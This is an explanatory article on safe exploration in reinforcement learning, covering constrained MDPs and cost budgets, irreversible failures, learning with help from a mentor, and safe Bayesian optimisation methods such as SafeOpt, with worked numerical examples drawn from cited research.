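# Keeping an AI system safe during its first attempts at a new task

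## What does it mean to be safe on the first attempts?

Safe exploration is the problem of getting a reinforcement learning system to learn a task without doing damage along the way. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards whatever earned more. It has to try different actions to find out which earn more, and some of those tries will go wrong. A bad try in a video game loses a few points, but on a robot, a power grid or somebody's email account it can do real damage. Bad tries tend to come early, while the system still has little data about the task.

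In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) used simulation to train a walking policy for a 19 kg two-legged robot. A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its next action from what it has observed. The team varied the friction of the simulated ground so that the policy would cope with a range of floors. They then tested the real robot on a plastic sheet coated with oil. The friction was outside the simulated range, and the policy failed in every trial. The team next collected about 30 minutes of data from the real robot, fitted a model of its movements to that data, and retrained the policy inside the model. The retrained policy succeeded in all five of its trials.

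So the robot could adapt, but the 30 minutes of data had to come from policies not yet adapted to oil. Dai and colleagues used 20 policies saved during the simulated training and argued that these stayed controllable enough to collect the data safely. They also list safe data collection as future work, which suggests they don't consider the problem solved.

A separate test shows why early attempts are so risky. They fitted a movement model to data from a single policy and used it to predict how a different policy would do. The model predicted steady walking, but in the full simulator that policy collapsed at once. A system with narrow data can therefore rate a disastrous action as good, which is arguably worse than having no estimate. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows a related pattern during training, with bursts of violations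 whenever the learner meets unfamiliar conditions.

### Reward, cost and budget

An episode is one attempt at a task, from a starting state to an end or a reset. Each step brings a reward and, in safe reinforcement learning, a cost, which is a number that records harm or rule-breaking. The budget $d$ is the largest total cost allowed in an episode.

Dai and colleagues combined cost with reward by subtracting a small penalty from the reward whenever a part of the robot other than its feet touched something. This approach is common and often works, but a policy can still score well despite causing harm if it earns enough reward elsewhere. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, give this as a reason to keep cost and reward separate. With a separate limit on cost, extra reward can't make up for harmful behaviour.

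The standard model built on this separation is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a reward function, a cost function and a budget. In the version that Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, use, $G$ is the sum of rewards over an episode and $G_c$ the sum of costs, and the goal is to find a policy $\pi$ that solves

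$$\max_\pi \ \mathbb{E}[G] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[G_c] \le d.$$

The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the expected value, which is the average over any randomness in where the episode starts, how the world responds, and what the policy does.

This formula describes one policy, but a system goes through many policies as it learns. Somebody has to decide which of them must stay within the budget.

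### Which policies must respect the budget?

Over $N$ episodes, the system uses policy $\pi_n$ in episode $n$, with expected cost $J_c(\pi_n)$. Researchers have placed three different safety requirements on this sequence of policies, and "our method satisfies the safety constraint" can mean any of them.

The final-policy demand, $J_c(\pi_N) \le d$, requires only that the policy be safe once learning is over. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) sorts algorithms by whether they guarantee safety during training or only after convergence, and several of the best-known ones have neither guarantee. This demand can permit a lot of unsafe behavior during training. In the simulated navigation tasks of *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (2024), two established methods needed roughly 1.5 million training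 steps to come within their budget of 25 per episode.

The average demand is $\frac{1}{N}\sum_n J_c(\pi_n) \le d$. It covers the whole learning period, but it lets episodes below the limit offset episodes above it. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out that a learner can oscillate around a good safe policy, violate its limits heavily on every other swing, and still have an acceptable total.

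The every-episode demand is that $J_c(\pi_n) \le d$ for all $n$ from 1 to $N$. In the strict sense, safe exploration means meeting this demand. Wendl and colleagues adopt it because they consider poor reward tolerable while a system learns, but not unsafe behaviour. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, adopt it for systems that encounter new tasks after deployment and learn them in the real world.

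Suppose the budget is 5 and the system gets 20 episodes. Its policy in the first episode has an expected cost of 24, and every later policy has an expected cost of 2. The total expected cost is 24 + 19 × 2 = 62, so the mean is 3.1 per episode.

| Demand | Figure to compare with the budget of 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final policy | 2 | met |
| Average over all episodes | 3.1 | met |
| Every episode | 24, in episode 1 | broken |

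Only the every-episode demand protects the first attempt. The average demand would have allowed a first episode with a cost of 62, more than twelve times the budget. It allows a worse start the longer the system behaves well afterward, so in a run of 100 episodes the first could have had a cost of 302.

Theorists have tried to fix this by adding up the overruns without letting savings cancel them. Zuo, Wang and He (2026) call this total the "strong" violation in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*. In the example, the strong violation is 19, while the ordinary sum is 62 − 100 = −38, which looks like a comfortable surplus. They prove that their algorithm keeps the strong violation nearly constant however long it runs, using a safety margin that is widest in the early episodes, when uncertainty is highest, and shrinks as data come in.

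That is an improvement, but it still doesn't meet the requirement of safety in every episode. A total that stays constant could come entirely from episode 1. The algorithm's first policy also picks every action with equal probability, before the margin can influence it. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) states that, without further assumptions about the task, one can promise safety only in most episodes. The exceptions are likely to be early episodes.

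### Rare disasters and permanent ones

Even the every-episode requirement, as written above, limits only the expected cost. Suppose a policy incurs no cost in 19 episodes out of 20 and a cost of 100 in the other one. Its expected cost is 5, so it always meets a limit of 5, even though one episode in 20 exceeds that limit twentyfold. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) objects to expected-cost limits because they don't distinguish rare severe events from frequent mild ones.

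Stricter limits can require the total cost to stay within the budget with probability 1, or cap the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. One can also limit the cost of every step, as *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) does, so that a low-cost step can't offset a high-cost one, though that limit, too, applies to the mean cost of a step. If costs are never negative and the budget is zero, an expected cost of zero forces the actual cost to be zero with probability 1. *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses this fact and sets the tolerance to zero for the methods it compares, aiming for near-certain safety. However, Wachi and colleagues note that policies under probability-1 limits usually earn less reward.

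How much this matters depends on whether the harm can be undone. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) note that most of the theory of exploration assumes ergodicity, which means that from any state, some policy leads to any other state. They describe this informally as the assumption that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually." A model helicopter that has crashed can't fly back to the launch pad, so the assumption is false for the helicopter, and the guarantees that rest on it don't hold.

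Moldovan and Abbeel's alternative resembles how a novice helicopter pilot learns. The pilot lifts the helicopter just off the ground, puts it down again, and for a long time stays low enough to land safely if the power were cut. They call a policy δ-safe if, whenever somebody recalls the system, it can be brought home with probability at least δ. They don't require certainty because, in most environments, some unlucky sequence of events could always break the machine.

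In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) use "catastrophe" to mean an error that cannot be repaired. They note that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash, however well it drives afterwards. In their view, finding a good policy is pointless if the search for it has already done irreparable damage.

The episode model assumes a reset, which returns the system to a starting state whatever happened before. In the worked example, the other 19 episodes can follow as described if the 24 stands for a scuffed floor, but not if it stands for a snapped leg, in which case the mean of 3.1 describes a run that never took place. Software actions also differ in whether they can be undone. A language agent (a language model that acts through tools such as a browser or a shell) can usually reverse an edit to a document, but not an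 email it has sent. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) traces the idea of reversibility back to robots and games, where researchers penalised systems for making states unreachable, and notes that for language agents they have mostly considered it when evaluating a system.

### Counting the failures

Two measures describe how often and by how much a system exceeds its budget. The violation rate is the share of episodes whose cost exceeds the budget. The excess cost is the average amount by which episodes exceed it, counting zero for those that don't, or $\mathbb{E}[\max(0, G_c - d)]$. If the system actually incurs the costs in the worked example, its violation rate is 1/20 = 5% and its excess cost is 19/20 = 0.95.

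Kwon and colleagues show that the excess cost equals the violation rate multiplied by the average overrun among the episodes that violate (0.05 × 19 in the example). The two measures can therefore lead to different conclusions about which method is safer. In one of their simulated walking tasks, one method broke the budget about half as often as another but had the same excess cost, because its overruns were twice as large. Which method is safer depends on whether larger overruns do more damage or any overrun does the same damage.

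Papers use different names for their safety measures, which makes it easy to compare the wrong figures. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports a "violation magnitude" that averages over only the violating episodes. In the worked example, that would be 19, which is twenty times the excess cost for the same run.

Both measures also have the same weakness as the average demand when someone pools them over a whole run. A violation rate of 5% here means certain failure on the first attempt and none after, though it could easily be read as a small risk on each attempt. To measure safety on first attempts, one has to run a system on many new tasks and calculate the rate for episode 1 alone. Kwon and colleagues plot both measures for each episode of their own method, and its results are clearly worst in the first episode.

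### What a system can bring to a new task

The phrase "safe exploration" dates back at least to the title of a paper by Moldovan and Abbeel. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) made it a standard topic in AI safety, though the paper described it as arguably already the most studied of the problems it discussed. The paper noted that common exploration methods choose actions at random or assume the best about untried actions, and so do nothing to avoid danger. A little prior knowledge can be enough to identify the safer option. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about them, and needs to know almost nothing about tigers to see that the book is safer.

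Some such knowledge has to be there from the start, since no first action can draw on data that the system has yet to collect. It comes in several forms:

- An assumption of smoothness, meaning that similar actions in similar states have similar results. A measurement in one place then carries information about its neighbourhood.
- A safe starting policy, cautious and probably mediocre, which somebody knows or assumes to respect the budget. Wendl and colleagues obtain theirs from old data or from a simulator.
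- Experience of related tasks. The walking robot had this, from many simulated floors, and on oil it wasn't enough.
- A model of the task that can drive a shield, a component that checks each proposed action and blocks or replaces unsafe ones. Amodei and colleagues describe a near relative: a helicopter may dive towards the ground as long as a trusted policy can still pull it out in time.
- Written rules, such as a hard-coded climb whenever the helicopter gets too low. These work well while the designers can list everything that might go wrong. For a system that runs a power grid they probably can't.
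- A person to ask. Plaut and colleagues let the learner consult a mentor in unfamiliar situations, and prove that under their assumptions it needs to ask less and less often.

Asking a person may well be the safest choice for a single slow decision, but Amodei and colleagues worried that a learner might have too many risky actions to check, or need answers faster than people can give them. In practice, people also sometimes fail to engage with safety features. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) attributes the self-driving car accidents it examines mainly to this failure, more than to any technical fault in the features. In one case, US accident investigators named the company's "inadequate safety culture" as the official cause.

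## Can a system find out what is dangerous without being told?

In general, it can't. Suppose a system has two actions, A and B, and has tried neither. In one possible world A is fatal and B is harmless, and in another the reverse is true. The two worlds look identical until the system acts, so any rule for choosing the first action picks A with the same probability $q$ in both. The rule therefore fails with probability $q$ in the first world and $1-q$ in the second. These probabilities add up to 1, so in at least one world the rule fails with probability at least $1/2$. A cleverer rule wouldn't help, because the system has no information about which world it is in.

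Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, puts the argument in terms of reward. In the first world, one action gives a reward of 1 at every step for as long as the system keeps choosing it. The other leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever, whatever the system does next. In the second world, the two actions are swapped. Kosoy calls the zero-reward state a trap and measures the damage by regret, which is how much less reward the system can expect than an optimal policy would collect. Theorists usually want regret to be sublinear, which means it grows more slowly than the length of the run, so the average loss per step shrinks to zero. A system in the trap loses 1 on every remaining step, and no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret in both worlds.

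One natural fix is to add a third action that is known to be harmless, such as standing still. This keeps the system safe but teaches it nothing about A or B. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, quantify this tradeoff for a system that faces a series of inputs. On each input, it either abstains, for a reward of exactly 0, or commits to a policy that earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Suppose there are 1,000 very unfamiliar inputs and two equally likely worlds. Committing earns 1 every time in the first world and loses 999 every time in the second. The system's expected regret is then at least about 500 whether or not it ever commits, although only committing can lead to disaster.

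Most untried actions have less than a 50% chance of being fatal, but small risks add up. If ten untried actions each have an independent 1% chance of being fatal, the chance that all ten are harmless is $0.99^{10} \approx 0.904$, which leaves about a 9.6% chance of disaster. For 100 such actions, the chance of disaster is about 63%. Because the risks are independent, the system learns nothing about the next action by surviving the last one. To do better, it needs some link between actions that lets it learn about one without trying it.

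A learned model of the world can supply such links, but not if it predicts only the average outcome. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) describes two environments with the same average prediction. Both offer a quick crossing and a slower detour, but in one the crossing sometimes leads to a state the system cannot leave. A planner that uses only the average behaves the same way in both, so it loses time in at least one.

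### Why guarantees usually assume recoverable errors

Many learning algorithms have proofs of sublinear regret. These proofs are consistent with the two-world argument because they assume either ergodicity, which rules out traps, or a reset after every episode. Plaut and colleagues point out a less obvious approach, which is to compare the system only with what was still possible from its current state. A system in a trap then counts as a success, since nothing it could do there would be better. Kosoy notes that algorithms built to have sublinear regret by this measure, across sufficiently general environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter.

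Moldovan and Abbeel's alternative is to explore only where the system can probably still get back, but this condition is hard to define exactly. Staying within states marked as safe is not enough. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) points out that a system can move from one safe state to another and still get stuck where no safe action remains. The paper therefore also requires a safe route to each new state and back.

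Moldovan and Abbeel argue that even this isn't enough when outcomes are random, because safety depends on the whole policy. In one of their examples, two policies begin with the same action and pass through the same state, but one is safe at a level of 0.8 and the other always reaches a dead end.

The system also needs to know how to get back, not just that a way back exists. In another of their examples, the way back runs through one state in the first world and a different state in the second, and the system can't tell which world it is in, as in the earlier two-world problem. They therefore require a single return policy that works with high enough probability across all the worlds the system considers possible. Deciding whether any exploration policy meets this requirement is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. Their algorithm instead checks a stricter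 condition that is easy to compute but rules out some safe exploration.

All of this relies on a prior belief about how the world works. That belief has to link different states and actions, so that the system can learn about an action before trying it. Moldovan and Abbeel call this ability critical for safety.

### What happens to a system that tries everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that when mistakes can be permanent, an asymptotically optimal system will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or incapacitated. Asymptotic optimality requires that in any computable environment the system's policy eventually becomes as good as any policy could be from its current position, so past mistakes don't count against it. The proof assumes that the true environment never offers near-maximal reward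 forever.

The first step of the proof shows that the system has to keep trying everything. Suppose it gives up on some course of action after $n$ attempts. There is a computable world that matches everything it has seen, but in which attempt $n+1$ would have brought maximal reward forever. The system would not be optimal in that world, so it can't give up.

Now suppose the system keeps getting opportunities to do something that destroys it with probability at least $\varepsilon$. After $m$ separate attempts, its chance of survival is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which goes to zero as $m$ grows. It can avoid eventual destruction only if the opportunities stop, which is what Cohen and colleagues mean by incapacitation. An advanced system that can no longer do anything dangerous to itself has lost much of its ability to act.

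The result concerns the very long run and doesn't predict when the disaster will happen. It also applies only to systems that must do well in every computable world, and a designer can drop that requirement. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a system that weighs possible worlds by their probability. A familiar action gives a reward of 0.5 per step. Another gives no reward until some unknown time and 1 per step from then on, and the system starts with a 50% probability that the time never comes. Trying the second action at the first step is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. After a failed attempt at step 100, trying again is worth less than 0.46, so it is best for the system to stop trying. This seems sensible, but it depends entirely on the probabilities the system started with.

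### Asking a mentor

Kosoy responds by letting the system hand some decisions to a mentor, as do Cohen and colleagues. Kosoy's guarantee covers only finitely many states and candidate worlds. Cohen and colleagues allow far more general worlds, but their idealized system reasons over every computable environment. Plaut and colleagues' 2026 result in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* allows infinitely many states and doesn't need that kind of reasoning.

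In this setting, the system gets one run of $T$ steps with no resets. At each step it observes the state and may ask the mentor, who shows the action they would take there. The system never observes rewards and starts with no knowledge of the environment. Regret now means the gap between the system's expected reward and the mentor's when both start from the same state and the two then act separately. If the system falls into a trap that the mentor would have avoided, the lost reward adds to its regret at every later step.

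The main assumption, local generalization, is a kind of smoothness. States are points in an $n$-dimensional space, and what the mentor does in one state must be nearly as safe in a nearby one:

$$|\mu(s, \pi^m(s)) - \mu(s, \pi^m(s'))| \le L\,\|s - s'\|$$

Here $\pi^m(s)$ is the mentor's action in state $s$, $\mu(s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ avoids catastrophe in state $s$, $\|s-s'\|$ is the distance between the two states, and $L$ is a constant. The final theorem applies the same condition to the probabilities of the next state. It also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples.

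An ordinary learning algorithm, trained on the mentor's answers, proposes an action. If the mentor has already shown that action in a state within distance $\varepsilon$ of the current one, the system takes it. Otherwise the system asks the mentor and copies the answer. It also occasionally asks at random, so that the learning algorithm keeps improving. At the first step there are no earlier answers, so the system always copies the mentor's action.

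The theorem states that the regret and the expected number of questions both grow no faster than

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

leaving aside logarithms and factors for $L$, the complexity of the policy class and the spread of the states. The exponent is below 1, so the average loss per step and the share of steps with a question both go to zero as runs get longer.

The proof limits both the number of mistakes the system makes and how much each one can raise the chance of catastrophe. For example, with $n = 1$, a million steps and constants ignored, the algorithm sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.001, so each mistake adds at most about 0.001 to the chance of catastrophe. About 32,000 random questions are enough to keep the number of mistakes to around 32. The extra chance of catastrophe over the whole run is then at most about 3%, and it shrinks for longer runs. The number of questions about unfamiliar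 states is also limited, because each answer makes the surrounding states more familiar.

Plaut and colleagues turn the bound on extra catastrophe into a bound on regret by considering what the mentor would have earned in the states that the system actually reached. This splits the regret into a loss from reaching worse states and a loss from choosing worse actions in them. The first is at most $T$ times the bound on extra catastrophe, since one mistake can reduce the reward at every later step. The second is at most the bound itself. In the example, the two limits add up to about 32,000 out of a possible million.

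These figures get much worse with more dimensions. For $n = 10$, the same formula gives about 534,000 questions in a million steps. Reducing the rate of questions to 1% would take $10^8$ steps for $n = 1$ and $10^{44}$ for $n = 10$. These are upper bounds, so a real system might need far fewer questions, but Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest starting with existing data could improve the bounds significantly.

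### When similar states differ in danger

Both assumptions are hard to drop. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) show in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that a system that rarely asks for help can fail when the mentor's policy is arbitrarily complicated. They divide the inputs into many sections, each with its own correct action, so an answer about one section reveals nothing about the others. The system must therefore guess in most sections. Each wrong guess carries a small risk, but over a long run these risks make catastrophe nearly certain, even though the mentor would have been perfectly safe.

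Without local generalization, a system can make a fatal mistake even if the mentor's policy is simple. Suppose the mentor takes a special action in just one of 1,000 sections, and any mistake is fatal. A system that asks 100 questions has at least a 90% chance of never asking about that section.

Plaut and colleagues note that a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, they argue, a better description of the situation would treat the two spots as dissimilar. That's fair, but the measure of similarity then has to include the knowledge of what is dangerous, and somebody still has to get that right. Their theorem assumes that the system measures similarity perfectly, and they acknowledge that reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is a major open problem.

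*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) gives an example of the difficulty. The experimenters trained a system on a video game in which the coin was always at the far right wall, then moved the coin. The system could ask an expert for help when it was uncertain which action to take. Asking improved its results, even when it asked very rarely. But it asked mostly at the right wall, after it had passed the coin, and hardly ever at the coin, so the help would have come too late if passing the coin had been fatal.

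### When the mentor is slow, wrong or absent

The theorem assumes that the mentor answers before the system has to act. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 60 metres while its mentor takes two seconds to reply, so a slow mentor is useful only if the system has a safe way to wait. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) note that late requests can lead to unrecoverable failures, while too many requests overload the supervisor. They trained a policy to ask when help was likely to be useful, which reduced unnecessary alerts. However, the policy learned from records of past interventions, which may not exist for a new task.

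The delay remains even when the supervisor decides when to step in. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), the supervisor intervenes once the accumulated error passes a threshold. This makes sense for a robot that drifts off course, but a single fatal action may come without warning.

A wrong mentor is a more basic problem, because the guarantee is only relative to the mentor. If the mentor takes an action that leads to a trap, a system that does the same has no regret. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no mentor is almost always safe in it. Kosoy's mentor can be mediocre, but must never take an action that leads to a trap and must sometimes take the best action. Cohen and colleagues add that people may avoid dangerous sequences of actions simply because the sequences are complex and unfamiliar, without being able to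 recognize them as dangerous. This is a reason to have the mentor choose the action rather than approve the system's choice.

Experiments with bad advisers can look more encouraging. In *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an expert that never crossed a simulated frozen lake still helped a learner do so in 98.5% of episodes. But falling through the ice only ended the episode, so the learner could discover where the expert was wrong without lasting harm. *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning* (2025) found that teachers became useful once their availability and accuracy both reached about 0.6. Advice that is wrong 40% of the time may speed up learning, but it would be a very poor basis for choosing between A and B.

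Liaw and Plaut give a guarantee even for a system with no mentor, provided some inputs are close to familiar ones. Their system starts with a policy that works well on familiar inputs, and they assume that the policy's reward changes only gradually as inputs become less familiar. The system always abstains outside a trusted region. It divides this region into small cells and commits to the policy in each one until the evidence shows that doing so causes harm. It makes some mistakes this way, but the assumption of gradual change limits how bad they can be. Regret is sublinear as long as the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, though it can be close to linear when very unfamiliar inputs are common. Liaw and Plaut note that good results in one cell could justify enlarging the trusted region around it, which their algorithm doesn't yet do.

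## How can a small region known to be safe be widened?

Liaw and Plaut suggest enlarging a trusted region wherever results are good. The idea predates their paper and has worked best for tuning a few numerical settings on a machine. Bayesian optimisation does this tuning in few trials by fitting a statistical model to the results so far and using it to choose the next trial. Ordinary versions may try any setting, including ones that break the machine. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced a safe version, SafeOpt, which starts from at least one setting known to be safe and works outwards.

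Each setting $x$ has an unknown score $f(x)$, which a test measures with some noise. A setting is safe if its score is at least a threshold $h$. Each setting is in effect a policy and each test an episode, so SafeOpt aims to meet the every-episode demand. The demand here applies to the underlying score, so a test of a safe setting can still give a measurement below $h$ because of noise.

### The calculation by hand

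Suppose the score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between settings. A test at $x$ then says something about every other setting $x'$, which must be safe if

$$f(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h,$$

where $d(x,x')$ is the distance between the two.

On a machine with one dial, if the known setting scores 2 above the safety threshold and the score changes by at most 0.5 per unit, every setting within 2/0.5 = 4 units is safe. The system can now test the setting 4 units away. If that setting scores 1 above the threshold, the safe region grows by another 2 units in that direction. If it only just meets the threshold, the region stops there. Measurement error makes each step smaller. If a measurement can be wrong by 0.4, a measured margin of 2 guarantees a true margin of only 1.6, which is enough for 3.2 units.

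Now suppose the true rate is 1 per unit. Then only settings within 2 units are sure to be safe, and a test at 3 units could score 1 below the threshold. The system would have no warning, because it can't tell from a measurement at one setting how fast the score changes around it.

### One round of SafeOpt

SafeOpt gets its bounds from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Before any tests, this distribution describes which functions are plausible. Each measurement then makes functions that don't fit it less likely. For every setting, the Gaussian process gives a best estimate $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which is small near tested settings and large far from them. A formula called the kernel determines how closely the scores of two settings are related, and its lengthscale is the distance over which the relation fades.

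A round has five steps:

1. For each setting, compute the interval $\mu \pm \beta\sigma$, where $\beta$ controls how cautious the system is. Keep only the part that overlaps with earlier intervals, so that the bounds never loosen.
2. Find the safe settings with the rule above, using the lower end of the interval in place of $f(x)$.
3. Among these, find the promising ones, whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound of any safe setting. The others can't be the best.
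4. Also find the boundary-expanding ones. These would make at least one more setting safe if their true score were as high as their upper bound.
5. Test whichever promising or boundary-expanding setting has the widest interval.

For example, suppose the interval for a setting near the border runs from 0.2 to 1.4 above the threshold, with $L = 0.5$. The lower bound guarantees safety only within 0.4 units of the setting, but the upper bound would extend this to 2.8 units. A test there is already known to be safe, and it might show that more settings are safe too.

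Step 4 is needed because the settings that widen the region are often mediocre. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always tests the safe setting with the highest upper bound, using 100 random functions with 100 starting points each. The simpler rule sometimes got stuck because it skipped low-scoring settings near the border that would have led to better ones.

SafeOpt has a proof that, under certain assumptions and with high probability, every test is safe and the method eventually comes close to the best setting it can safely reach. On real film ratings, where those assumptions hold only roughly, it occasionally made an unsafe recommendation.

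### Thirty flights with a quadrotor

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, ran the first test of safe Bayesian optimisation on a real robot. They tuned two numbers in the controller that moves a small four-rotor drone in one direction. In each test, the drone had to move 1 metre, and the computer scored its flight over 5 seconds. The score also served as the safety measure, since unstable controllers usually score much worse. The safety threshold had to be below the initial controller's score, because otherwise no neighbouring setting would have counted as safe.

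The grid held 10,000 combinations, some of which were certain to crash the drone. The team started from a stable but poor controller and set $\beta = 2$. They dropped the separate constant $L$ and accepted any setting whose own lower bound was above the threshold. The first tests stayed close to the starting point, later ones spread out to widen the region, and the last ones refined the best area. In 30 tests the algorithm never tried a setting that performed below the threshold, and it found a fast, smooth controller. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have begun with a combination that makes the drone unstable.

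That is a good result for a first attempt, but the sample is small. Even if the 30 tests were independent, seeing no failures would be compatible with a failure rate of almost 10% per test.

### When actions change the state

SafeOpt assumes that a test doesn't affect which tests are possible next. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) notes that this allows simpler algorithms and stronger guarantees than in systems with states. When actions do change the state, Gaussian process bounds aren't enough on their own, so Turchetta and colleagues' 2016 work on finite Markov decision processes also requires the safe route back described earlier.

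A 2017 method by Berkenkamp and others handles continuous states with a Lyapunov function, which gives each state a number, similar to energy, that falls at every step under a stable controller. If the number falls throughout a region bounded by one of its levels, the system can't leave that region. With better data about how the system moves, the method can then certify a larger region. But Wendl and colleagues point out that the method needs someone to reset the system at every time step and must divide the state space into a grid. They add that the guaranteed methods for finite systems are also hard to compute for large problems.

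### Where the smoothness assumption comes from

Somebody has to supply the kernel, and usually $L$ as well, before the first test. Berkenkamp and colleagues set the lengthscale to 0.05 because they judged that changing either number by 0.05 to 0.1 leads to very different performance. They argue that one can usually err on the side of caution by choosing a short lengthscale and a large variance, though this requires more tests. In an application to spinal therapy, Sui and colleagues instead fitted the kernel to data from 351 electrical stimulations of injured rats. This works well when such data exist, but somebody had to run those tests without the algorithm's protection.

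The guarantee also depends on how wide the intervals are. In Sui and colleagues' proof, the multiplier is the square root of

$$2B + 300\,\gamma_t \log^3(t/\delta),$$

where $t$ is the number of the test, $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure, and $\gamma_t$ measures how much $t$ tests can reveal. $B$ limits the function's norm, which is roughly a measure of how large and wiggly the function is by the standards of the kernel. For the tenth test, with $\delta = 0.05$, $\gamma_t = 1$ and even $B = 0$, the multiplier is about 211. With intervals of 211 standard deviations on each side, almost nothing new would ever count as safe.

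Practitioners therefore use a smaller multiplier. In *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) found that most practical applications set it to a constant such as 2 or 3. They say this often invalidates the guarantee, though the resulting behaviour may still be usefully cautious.

### What happens when the prior is wrong

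The kernel and its parameters make up the prior, the system's assumptions before it has any data. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) shows in numerical experiments that constant multipliers can produce intervals that miss the true function, even in fairly easy cases. Tighter theoretical bounds now exist that are only slightly wider than the usual constants, but they still need a correct value of $B$. Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers currently have no reliable way to derive this value from what they know about a machine. When the researchers set $B$ too low, the algorithm significantly violated its safety limit.

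The problem also occurs outside simulations. Stenger and colleagues cite a 2019 study that reported safety violations caused by badly chosen kernel parameters. Many researchers fix these parameters in advance, but it's often unclear how to choose them for a function nobody has measured.

One response is to estimate $B$ from the data. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, generate many random functions that fit the measurements so far, compute the norm of each, and choose a value near the top of the range. With few measurements, the random functions differ widely, so the estimate tends to be more cautious early on, when caution matters most. Tokmak and colleagues prove that their algorithm is safe with high probability, and they tested it on simulated robots and a real inverted pendulum. However, the proof assumes that the norm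 of the true function is drawn from the same distribution as the norms of the random ones. This is arguably easier to accept than a guess at $B$, but it still concerns a function that nobody has seen. If the estimate is too high, exploration can also stop too soon.

Fiedler and colleagues avoid using $B$. Their algorithm decides what is safe with the hand calculation above, using only $L$ and a limit on measurement error. The Gaussian process still helps to choose among the safe settings, but a mistake in it can no longer cause an unsafe test. Engineers can sometimes get $L$ from physics or a detailed simulator, so the guarantee rests on a number that people can discuss and check. However, the example with a true rate of 1 still applies fully to this algorithm.

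A wrong or unsupported prior doesn't always lead to harm. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) compared a version of SafeOpt with an algorithm of this kind on a simulated car controller with one, two and three parameters. Neither algorithm had any violations in 100 runs of each experiment, but SafeOpt's record, unlike the other algorithm's, depended on a suitable choice of kernel.

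### Learning the prior from earlier tasks

If a machine has done similar jobs before, data from those jobs can help to choose the prior. This is a form of meta-learning, which means training on many related tasks so that a new one needs little data. The prior may be too confident, however, about a task unlike the old ones. Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*, guard against this in two ways.

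The researchers first test simple kernels on data from earlier tasks. For each task, they fit the model to the first part of the data and check whether its intervals contain the later measurements. For the safety function, they accept only kernels whose intervals contain every later measurement, and among these they look for the one with the narrowest intervals. They then train neural networks to produce a more detailed prior, with a penalty for departing from the simple prior given by the chosen kernel. They apply the penalty at random points across the whole range of settings, so the detailed prior stays close to the simple, cautious one where old data are scarce. The penalty comes from *Meta-Learning Reliable Priors in the Function Space*, which describes the uncertainty estimates of earlier meta-learning methods as often overconfident.

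The main experiment tuned three numbers in the controller of a high-precision positioning machine, with a limit on vibration. The tasks differed in how far the machine had to move, from 10 micrometres to 10 millimetres. The team trained the method on 20 tasks with 400 measurements each, then evaluated it on at least four unseen tasks, with five runs per task. They compared it with SafeOpt and a related algorithm without the learned prior. With the learned prior, the method reached near-optimal settings much faster, both in simulations of 200 tests and in runs of about 40 tests on the real machine. No method violated the limit.

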